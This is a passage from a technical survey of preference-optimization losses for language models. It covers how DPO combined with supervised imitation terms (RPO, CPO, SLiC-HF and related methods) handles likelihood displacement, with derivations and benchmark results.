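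$$\lambda > \beta u \left(\frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1\right).$$

When the ratio is below 1, DPO alone ($\lambda = 0$) raises the chosen response's probability. If the ratio is 4 and $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ must exceed 0.15 at the first step. This threshold falls as $u$ shrinks, so with a smaller $\lambda$, the chosen response may lose probability early in training before the imitation term stops the decline.

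The imitation term also affects the margin, which changes in proportion to

$$\beta u\, \|g_w - g_l\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right).$$

To first order, DPO by itself can only widen the margin. The imitation term narrows it when $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, which is also the condition under which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response. So on a single pair, the imitation term narrows the margin whenever it is needed to offset a drop in that probability.

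### A one-parameter example

The conflict is easy to calculate in a model with a single parameter, $\theta$. Suppose the model gives each of three responses a probability proportional to $e^{\theta f}$, where $f$ is 1 for the chosen response, 2 for the rejected one and −1 for an unrated third. The reference policy is uniform ($\theta = 0$), and $\beta = 1$. Raising $\theta$ makes the chosen response more likely relative to the third, but it increases the rejected response's relative probability even more.

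The log-ratio of chosen to rejected is $\theta(1 - 2) = -\theta$, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\theta}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} = -\theta + \log\left(e^{\theta} + e^{2\theta} + e^{-\theta}\right).$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $\theta$ decreases, and the third response ends up with all the probability. The imitation loss is smallest where the average of $f$ under the model equals 1, which happens when $e^{3\theta} = 2$, or $\theta \approx 0.23$. At that value, the rejected response is the most likely of the three. At the starting point, the DPO loss has slope $1/2$ and the imitation loss has slope $-1/3$, so their gradients oppose each other even though both terms favor the same response.

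The table gives the policy that minimizes the combined loss for several values of $\lambda$.

| Weight on imitation term | Chosen | Rejected | Unrated third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (comparison alone) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Imitation alone | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

With equal weights, the model ranks the pair correctly, but the third response is still the most likely and the chosen one is slightly less likely than at the start. At a weight of 1.5, the two slopes cancel and training doesn't change the model. This is also the threshold from the previous formula, since $g_w = 1/3$ and $g_l = 4/3$ give a ratio of 4. Above 1.5, the chosen response gains probability, but the rejected one becomes more likely than it. No weight both raises the chosen response's probability and ranks it above the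 rejected one, because the model's single parameter can't do both. A second parameter that separated the two responses would make this possible.

The example also contradicts the argument in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that a DPO step never reduces the difference between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. When training uses only the comparison, that difference starts at zero, rises to about 0.09 and returns to zero as the third response gains nearly all the probability. Only the difference in log-probabilities is sure to grow.

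### Likelihood displacement in language models

Razin and colleagues, who coined the term likelihood displacement, call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The displacement had previously been attributed to limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with two responses of one token each.

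Displacement occurred in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost nearly all its probability, but to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

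The cause resembles the one-parameter example. A language model scores each token $z$ by the inner product of a hidden embedding $h$, which represents the text so far, and a vector $W_z$ that belongs to the token. A DPO step moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the score of token $z$ in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}).$$

If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, their shared component cancels and the remaining direction can point toward an unrelated or opposite token. Replacing $h$ with $\theta$ and $W_z$ with $f$ gives the earlier model, where these products are −1 for the chosen response, −2 for the rejected one and +1 for the third. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding were fixed, the chosen token's probability could never fall.

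For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2$ but needs only one forward pass through the data. To test the score, models were trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons, the chosen responses always lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained it in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier study had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict this drop in log-probability. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected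 response was often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all hidden embeddings have positive inner products and a longer response adds more of these products to the score.

More data can make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues showed that, for one-token responses, training on a pair from a different prompt can lower the chosen response's probability even if the two pairs have no response in common. The threshold for $\lambda$ above applies to a single pair, so a weight large enough for each pair alone may be too small for the whole dataset.

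In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tracked where the lost probability went by training a small network on 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in a comparison. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the loss's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation is incomplete because training changes the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. DPO gives $g_w$ and $g_l$ coefficients of equal size that shrink as the margin grows, so the imbalance must come from the gradients themselves and how much they overlap.

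Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to compute 11 × 12, then trained it with DPO on its own correct and incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely answer, which was wrong. The correct answers became more probable, but so did the omitted one. An imitation term is meant to make the chosen responses more probable on average, but a wrong answer outside the training data can still become more probable when that happens.

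### Deriving the imitation term from pessimism

The argument so far for an imitation term is that it repairs a side effect. Liu and colleagues instead derive the same term from the uncertainty of a reward learned from limited data. Their method is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and its derivation has four steps.

The first step defines a cautious objective. Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they can differ widely on responses outside the data. Liu and colleagues judge each policy by the reward function that is least favorable to it, among those that still fit reasonably well. Let $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ be the reward-model loss on the comparisons and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ a baseline policy. The objective is

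$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\substack{y \sim \pi \\ y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \mathcal{L}_D(r) \right\}.$$

The coefficient $\eta$ sets how much worse the minimization may fit the comparisons to lower the policy's reward. The objective includes a baseline because comparisons identify only differences in reward. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the minimization can give $c$ a very low reward without fitting the comparison any worse, so a policy that answers $c$ scores badly. If the baseline answers $a$, a policy that also answers $a$ has a reward difference of zero under every reward function.

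The second step exchanges the maximum and the minimum. A minimax theorem allows this under conditions discussed below, though it is not valid in general. The problem then becomes a search for a single reward function, with the best policy calculated for each candidate.

The third step uses the formula for the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO. For a given $r$, the best policy is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and the value of the reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

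$$\min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] + \mathcal{L}_D(r) \right\}.$$

The bracket compares what the best policy could achieve under this reward with what the baseline achieves. It penalizes reward functions that rate some other response far above the baseline's.

The last step writes the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r$. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel, leaving $-\beta \log \pi_r(y' \mid x)$ plus a constant. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the model in training gives

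$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big].$$

This is a single-stage loss with a mixing weight of $\eta\beta$ on the imitation term. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, that term is the usual imitation loss on those responses, though the derivation allows other texts.

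### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the resulting policy's expected true reward falls short of that of any competing policy $\pi$ by at most an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons.

One is coverage, meaning that the comparisons must be informative about the competing policy. Write $\Delta^\star$ for the true difference in reward between two responses and $\Delta_r$ for the difference under a candidate reward function $r$. The coverage coefficient is

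$$C = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta^\star - \Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\Delta^\star - \Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the error on responses from the competing policy and the baseline, and the denominator is the typical error on the data. The guarantee requires $C$ to be finite for the competing policy, but not for every policy. This is a fairly weak requirement, but it means the guarantee covers only policies for which $C$ is finite. It excludes a policy that answers $c$ in the three-response example, because a reward function can be correct on $a$ and $b$ but wrong on $c$. If the best response lies outside the data, the theory doesn't guarantee that RPO will find it.

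The reward class must also contain the true reward, with values between 0 and some bound $R$. The one-parameter model breaks this assumption if the third response is the worst. Its implied rewards are proportional to $\theta f$, so any $\theta$ that ranks the chosen response above the rejected one also ranks the third above both. No value of $\theta$ can then represent the true reward, which is why adding imitation couldn't fix that model.

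Swapping the maximum and minimum requires the set of reward functions to be compact and the objective to be "convex-like" in the reward, which holds whenever the set is convex, as it is for linear reward models. The functions that one neural network can represent usually don't form a convex set, and in practice training finds a $\theta$ with low loss rather than the exact minimum.

The size of the bound matters as well. It is

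$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the reward class. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 5, that $C$ and $\iota$ are both 1, and that the KL term is zero. The bound then drops below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 30 million comparisons. The theorem gives a reason to add an imitation term but doesn't certify a model trained on tens of thousands of pairs. It also sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the weight on imitation should fall roughly as $1/N$. That fits the purpose of the term, since more comparisons leave less uncertainty to guard against.

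### Whether β can do the same job

Liu and colleagues argue that tuning DPO's coefficient, $\beta$, can't replace the imitation term, because $\beta$ only scales the gradient, while the imitation term changes its direction. This is right for a single pair, where the DPO step is $\beta u\,(g_w - g_l)$, which points along $g_w - g_l$ whatever the value of $\beta$.

Training, however, sums over many pairs, and the step becomes

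$$\beta \sum_i \sigma(-\beta m_i)\,\big(g_{w,i} - g_{l,i}\big).$$

Now $\beta$ affects how much each pair counts. If one pair has a margin of 2 and another has a margin of −2, the second gets about 1.2 times the weight of the first at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 7.4 times at $\beta = 1$. This changes the direction of the summed gradient unless the two pairs' gradients point in the same direction. The claim holds for a whole dataset only at the first step, when every margin is zero.

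*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this weighting matters. Suppose the reference policy favors a rejected response by 3 in log-probability and training has cut this to 1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but the margin relative to the reference is already 2. At $\beta = 1$ the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it would be 0.45. Even a reference model that had already undergone preference training favored the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

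The argument by Liu and colleagues holds in a narrower form. Changing $\beta$ only reweights the differences $g_w - g_l$ and never adds a separate pull toward the chosen responses. It also can't stop displacement on a single pair, since a step that lowers the chosen response's probability at one value of $\beta$ lowers it at every value.

### RPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two supervised fine-tuned models, Mistral and Gemma, with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They added the imitation loss on chosen responses with $\eta = 0.005$ and kept all other settings the same as for DPO. For both models, the chosen responses had a markedly higher log-probability during training under RPO than under DPO.

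GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 150 held-out prompts. Two public benchmarks that also use GPT-4 as the judge provided further scores. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often the judge prefers a model's answer to one from an older version of GPT-4, with and without a correction for length.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
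|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected (%) | 17.27 | 21.01 | 13.69 | 13.85 |

Every difference favors RPO, but most are small. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so neither 56% nor 54% is clearly different from an even split. The Gemma models are almost tied on AlpacaEval. Most of the gain over the supervised models came from the preference comparisons, since DPO alone beat the Mistral starting model 77% of the time and RPO 79%.

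A further experiment with Gemma averaged the imitation loss over tokens and gave it a coefficient of 0.2. Compared with DPO, this raised accuracy from 45.3% to 49.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.7% to 79.1% on the easier part of ARC, a science exam. Scores did not improve on the harder part of ARC or the standard version of a programming test. Mathematics may benefit more because a correct solution allows less variation than advice does, so lowering its probability does more harm, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

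The strength of the imitation term in the main runs is unclear. If the weight was $\eta\beta$, as in the formula, the term's pull on the chosen response at the first step was 1% of DPO's. If the code multiplied the imitation loss by $\eta$ alone, and $\beta$ was 0.01, as the training settings suggest for the Mistral series, the two pulls were equal at that step.

### Whether an imitation term is enough

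Razin and colleagues tested the imitation term where displacement is most harmful. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model generated two responses, and an automatic judge labeled each as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses with the same label. In over 70% of cases, both responses were refusals.

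DPO training had the opposite of its intended effect. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Before training, for example, Llama wrote two polite refusals to draft an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but afterward it wrote the email. Most of the comparisons trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and the chosen refusals lost probability to compliant responses.

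Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first added an imitation term on the chosen responses. The second replaced the model's own responses with human-labeled ones from a variety of other models. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses during training.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
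|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labeled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The imitation term solved likelihood displacement as defined, turning a large loss of log-probability for the chosen responses into a gain. It also stopped the refusal rate from falling. Filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though the chosen responses still lost much of their probability. The log-probabilities followed the same pattern when IPO, a related preference loss, replaced DPO.

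The log-probability of the chosen responses is thus an unreliable guide to behavior. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and a model can become less likely to use one wording while refusing more often. Most pairs in the filtered set contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so the probability lost by a chosen refusal likely went to other refusals. An imitation term protects the probability of the chosen wording but doesn't remove the uninformative comparisons, which continue to push the model in directions that have little to do with safety.

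The test covered one narrow task and two fairly small models. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there. Preventing it may therefore bring little benefit in that setting, and the modest differences between RPO and DPO are consistent with this.

A later proposal by Jian and colleagues treats supervised fine-tuning as an inner problem and DPO as an outer one, instead of adding the two losses. It also penalizes the model when $\|g_l\|$ exceeds $\|g_w\|$, because a small DPO step can't lower the chosen response's probability if that response's gradient is at least as large as the rejected response's. They report better results than standard DPO on reasoning and summarization. But the penalty doesn't work in every case. In the one-parameter example, the two norms differ by exactly 1 for every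 $\theta$ below 0.23, so the penalty would have zero slope at the starting point and wouldn't move the model.

Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, treats the reference policy as neutral on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, so DPO keeps a strong gradient until the model itself ranks the chosen response higher. Adding an imitation term may not correct the ranking. The term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response after DPO's weight has faded, but it also raises the probability of the rejected response if the two are similar.

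## Which text the supervised term imitates

The imitation terms in the last section all raised the probability of the chosen response in a comparison, but developers can instead use a human reference answer to the same prompt, an item from a separate demonstration set, or the model's own earlier output. For the Reddit post about a first date at the beach, these four options could be the summary a labeler chose, the poster's own summary, summaries of unrelated posts, and the best of several attempts by the model in training. In many recent datasets, the model itself wrote both responses in every comparison, so the chosen response is also the model's own output.

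### The chosen response

Imitating the chosen response adds no independent evidence about what people demonstrate, because the comparison already contains that text and the judgment in its favor. The imitation term depends on the chosen response alone, and it adds the assumption that this response is worth producing. DPO's loss requires only that the chosen response be better than the rejected one, since it depends only on the margin between them.

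The preferred response can still be a poor one to imitate, because labelers sometimes have to choose between two bad answers. Suppose two responses to an arithmetic problem both reach a wrong result, and a labeler prefers the one with clearer working. The preference term trains the model toward clearer working, but the imitation term also trains it to reproduce the wrong result. The pair contains no correct solution that would expose the mistake.

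DPO-Positive, which the company Abacus.AI published in 2024, makes a weaker assumption. It only discourages the chosen response from becoming less likely than it was under the reference policy:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -h_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The penalty is zero unless the chosen response falls below its original probability. When it does, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction of $(1+\lambda)\,g_w - g_l$. With $\lambda = 50$, the value Abacus.AI used, a small step raises the chosen response's log-probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is less than $51\|g_w\|^2$, compared with $\|g_w\|^2$ for DPO alone. Unlike this penalty, an ordinary imitation term keeps raising the response's probability after it has returned to its original value.

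Meta used an ordinary supervised term for Llama 3 in 2024, with a weight of 0.2 on the imitation loss and $\beta = 0.1$ in DPO. It wanted to preserve the output format and stop the chosen responses from losing probability. Some of the imitated text contained new evidence. Meta encouraged its annotators to improve the response they had preferred, so some prompts had an edited response that ranked above both originals. An edited response is partly a human demonstration, because it can contain wording that no model proposed.

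### Reference answers written by people

A human reference answer is independent of the comparisons, so it can add information, and it can also conflict with them. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, tried both human references and the model's own output as the imitated text, using the Reddit summaries. Write $y_{\text{im}}$ for that text. Their loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{im}} \mid x),$$

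with $\delta = 1$. The first part, a hinge loss, falls until the chosen summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Beyond that point it has no gradient, and only the imitation term still acts on the example. The paper never gives the value of $\lambda$.

In the main version, a supervised model with 770 million parameters generated eight summaries of each post. A larger ranking model, trained on human comparisons, sorted them into chosen and rejected summaries. The supervised term imitated either the poster's own summary or the best-ranked of the eight. The last column shows how often the ranking model ranked the trained model's summaries above the posters' own.

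| Training | Imitated text | Preferred to posters' summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Posters' summaries | 45.0 |
| Further imitation | Best-ranked samples | 65.4 |
| SLiC-HF | Posters' summaries | 86.2 |
| SLiC-HF | Best-ranked samples | 85.5 |

Imitating the posters' summaries rather than the best-ranked samples made almost no difference, even though labelers often prefer model summaries to the posters'. When a reward model that scored summaries one at a time chose the pairs, the best-ranked samples came out ahead instead, by about one point. The choice probably mattered little because the model had already trained on the posters' summaries until its loss on held-out examples stopped improving. Near that minimum the average gradient of the imitation loss is small, so the term mostly resists departures from the supervised model. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe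 it as a substitute for the KL penalty that doesn't need a second copy of the model. $\lambda$ may also have been too small for the choice of text to matter.

Further imitation of the best samples added about 20 points, and the loss with comparisons added about 20 more. The ranking model both selected the training pairs and scored the results, which could inflate these figures, but human raters agreed on the order. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the poster's 13%, and those of the two imitation-only models 5% each. SLiC-HF's summaries were about ten words longer than the others, but raters still scored them higher when length was similar.

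### When the reference is worse than the model's output

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, argue that human reference translations are often worse than the output of strong models, so a model that only imitates the references can't get much better than they are. To compare the references with model output, they used 2,009 sentences per direction from FLORES-200, a professionally translated dataset, pairing English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA, translated the same sentences. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated every translation against the source text, without using the reference as a standard.

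| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beats reference (%) | XCOMET | Beats reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Reference | 85.31 | | 88.82 | |
| | ALMA | 88.33 | 73.2 | 92.68 | 60.2 |
| | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79.4 | 94.66 | 54.3 |
| From English | Reference | 87.85 | | 94.42 | |
| | ALMA | 85.62 | 42.2 | 93.07 | 35.5 |
| | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49.1 | 94.21 | 38.1 |

On average, the models' translations scored higher than the references only when the target language was English. In translations from English, the references scored slightly higher, although the models' translations still outscored them on a large minority of sentences.

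The way FLORES-200 was made probably explains part of the difference. Its translators worked from English originals, so for translation into English, the "reference" is the original sentence and the "source" is a human translation of it. The paper's main example of a flawed reference fits this pattern. The English text refers to a politician's "fifth CEP in four years", while the Chinese text and both models' translations spell out the name of the electoral council. If the translator added the name to help Chinese readers, the English sentence is incomplete as a translation, but not because of a human translation error. Translation from English is the fairer test of the human translators, who did at least as well as the models on average in that direction.

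This objection doesn't defeat the case for replacing some references, since the models also often beat them when translating from English. Xu and colleagues collected three translations of each sentence: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They used the translation with the highest average score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response, and discarded the third. References make up only 17% to 27% of the resulting preference data, depending on the language. Scoring models, not people, judged these comparisons. Xu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4 with Google Translate on about 2,100 sentences, but the two systems won almost equally often, and adding these judgments to the training data barely changed the results.

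The loss of contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the imitation term. The preference term is DPO with a uniform reference policy, which cancels out. This saves the memory and computation that a second model would need.

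Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dropping the reference policy. They prove that, up to a constant, the preference term is an upper bound on DPO's loss when the reference is an ideal policy that reproduces the chosen translations. The result offers weaker support than it may seem to. In the proof, the ideal policy gives the chosen translation a probability of one, which leaves zero for the rejected one. The bounded quantity then reduces to

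$$-\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

which has no minimum. The imitation term has a simpler origin. It comes from a constraint on the KL divergence between the same ideal policy and the model, which equals $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ when the ideal policy puts all its probability on the chosen translation.

The stronger case for CPO comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on the same data in three ways and tested the results on separate translation benchmarks, where they obtained these average scores:

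| Training | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA at the start | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Imitation of chosen text only | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| Human references | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |

The paper cites an estimate that when two systems differ by 1.24 points on either metric, the metric and human judges agree on which is better about 80% of the time. For a difference of 0.2 points, they agree only about 55% of the time. The small drops from imitation alone and most of those from DPO are therefore weak evidence that translations got worse. CPO's gain of 3.1 points on KIWI-XXL when translating from English is large by this standard. When translating into English, imitation alone produced about 70%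 of CPO's gain on XCOMET.

The benefit of imitation may therefore depend on the translation direction. In another experiment, leaving out GPT-4's translations reduced quality most for translation into English, while leaving out ALMA's reduced it most for translation from English. Much of the benefit into English may come from copying a stronger translator, while the contrast with rejected translations seems to matter more from English. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with scrambled copies of the chosen ones, the from-English score on KIWI-XXL fell from 85.74 to 83.13, even though the imitated text stayed the same. Scrambled sentences are easy to reject and give the model little help with subtle errors.

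They also added the imitation term to ordinary DPO, with its reference policy, and results clearly improved in both directions. DPO therefore performed poorly here at least partly because it lacked the imitation term.

The same scoring models picked the chosen translations and graded the results, so the evaluation risks being circular. Xu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Selecting the data with only one of the scoring models still improved the other's scores. BLEURT, a metric from a different family, rose by about one point. Four bilingual raters also scored 400 translations from Chinese to English, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. The raters did not score translations from English, where the largest gains appeared. In that direction, BLEU, which measures overlap with the references, fell from 31.9 to 27.0. A model that stops imitating references can lose overlap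 even as its translations improve, so the drop isn't strong evidence against CPO.

The CPO paper also argues that the metrics must be hard to game, because DPO and imitation on the same data sometimes lowered the scores. This argument is less convincing, since those methods may have optimized the preferences less effectively than CPO did.

### The model's own output

Samples from the model itself are easy to collect and already likely under the model. They can serve as useful targets if something outside the model identifies the good ones.

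In iterative reasoning preference optimization, which researchers at Meta and New York University introduced in 2024, the model writes many solutions to each problem, and the trainer uses an answer key to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. The loss combines DPO with imitation of the correct solutions, and the new model writes the solutions for the next round. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first round raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 55.6% to 73.1%. DPO without the imitation term reached 61.8%.

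In an ordinary comparison, a labeler may prefer one wrong solution to another. Here, checking against the answer key ensures that every imitated solution ends in the right answer. This makes the assumption behind the imitation term much safer, although a solution can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*. They trained models with DPO and an imitation loss on the models' own reasoning, choosing from 20 samples per prompt. One training set paired random correct samples with random incorrect ones. The other paired the samples with the highest and lowest scores for reasoning quality, regardless of whether their final answers were right. The score combined the model's confidence in its text with the reasoning's coherence and its relevance to the question and answer. Training on the second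 set gave better results across the benchmarks. Both loss terms used the same pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from imitating better reasoning.

The developers of InternVL, a family of open models that process images and text, use a related loss called mixed preference optimization (MPO). It has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}.$$

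The quality loss evaluates each response separately, pushing the reward of chosen responses above a running average and that of rejected ones below it. Its standard is therefore absolute, like the imitation term's, but it also applies to rejected text. The InternVL model generated most of the responses. For questions with a known answer, correct responses became the chosen ones. For open-ended questions, the model generated the chosen response with the image as input and finished the rejected response without it.

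The evidence is less favorable for ordinary chat. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, tested the separate components of more than ten preference losses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. They tested the imitation term, with a weight of 0.1, only on top of length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its length. They did not add it to plain DPO or train on it alone, so the ablation can't isolate its effect. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 under two judges:

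| Judge | Win rate | Length-normalized DPO | With imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Length-corrected (%) | 44.27 | 39.90 |
| GPT-4 | Uncorrected (%) | 42.37 | 38.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | Length-corrected (%) | 61.37 | 60.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | Uncorrected (%) | 58.94 | 58.94 |

The paper concludes that the term can greatly reduce performance, but only the GPT-4 results support this. With Llama as the judge, the difference is at most one point. The best of five chat answers is less useful as a target than a correct solution to a math problem. The chat answer may be only slightly better than what the model usually writes, and continued imitation could keep the model near that level after it has learned the ranking from the preference term.

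In the same experiments, CPO scored 31.9% after one pass over the data and DPO scored 38.0%, although CPO had done better than DPO in translation. One difference is that the chosen translations often came from GPT-4, a stronger system than the model in training, whereas Llama was trained to imitate only its own answers. CPO also lacks a reference policy, so the imitation term can't be solely responsible for the gap.

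### Demonstrations without comparisons

A separate demonstration set can teach the model about prompts that have no comparison data, but an ordinary imitation loss treats every example in the set as equally good. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate how much harm this does in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*.

The experiments trained Mistral-7B on small samples of 611 or 6,113 comparisons from UltraFeedback, plus 20,786 responses from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. The simplest method summed the DPO loss and an imitation loss on the UltraChat responses, with a weight of 1 on the imitation loss. Another version replaced DPO with SimPO, a related method that uses no reference policy, and averaged the imitation loss over tokens.

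The paper's own method, semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO), is designed to sort the extra UltraChat responses by quality. It uses the comparisons to learn the reward threshold that best separates chosen from rejected responses. It then raises the reward of UltraChat responses that score above the threshold and lowers the reward of those that score below it. The loss puts most of its weight on the comparisons at first and gradually shifts it toward the UltraChat responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

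| Method | 611 comparisons (%) | 6,113 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO with imitation | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| SimPO with imitation | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

Adding the UltraChat responses as plain demonstrations raised the win rate by 9 to 12 points. Sorting them, as SSPO does, added only 0.2 and 0.5 points over DPO with imitation. *RainbowPO* reports standard errors of about 0.8 points on the same benchmark, so these differences could easily be noise. SimPO with imitation is the closer comparison, however, because SSPO takes its reward from SimPO. SSPO beat that method by 1.6 and 2.7 points. Treating every example as equally good therefore lowered the win rate only slightly in this experiment, and by much less than using the examples raised it.

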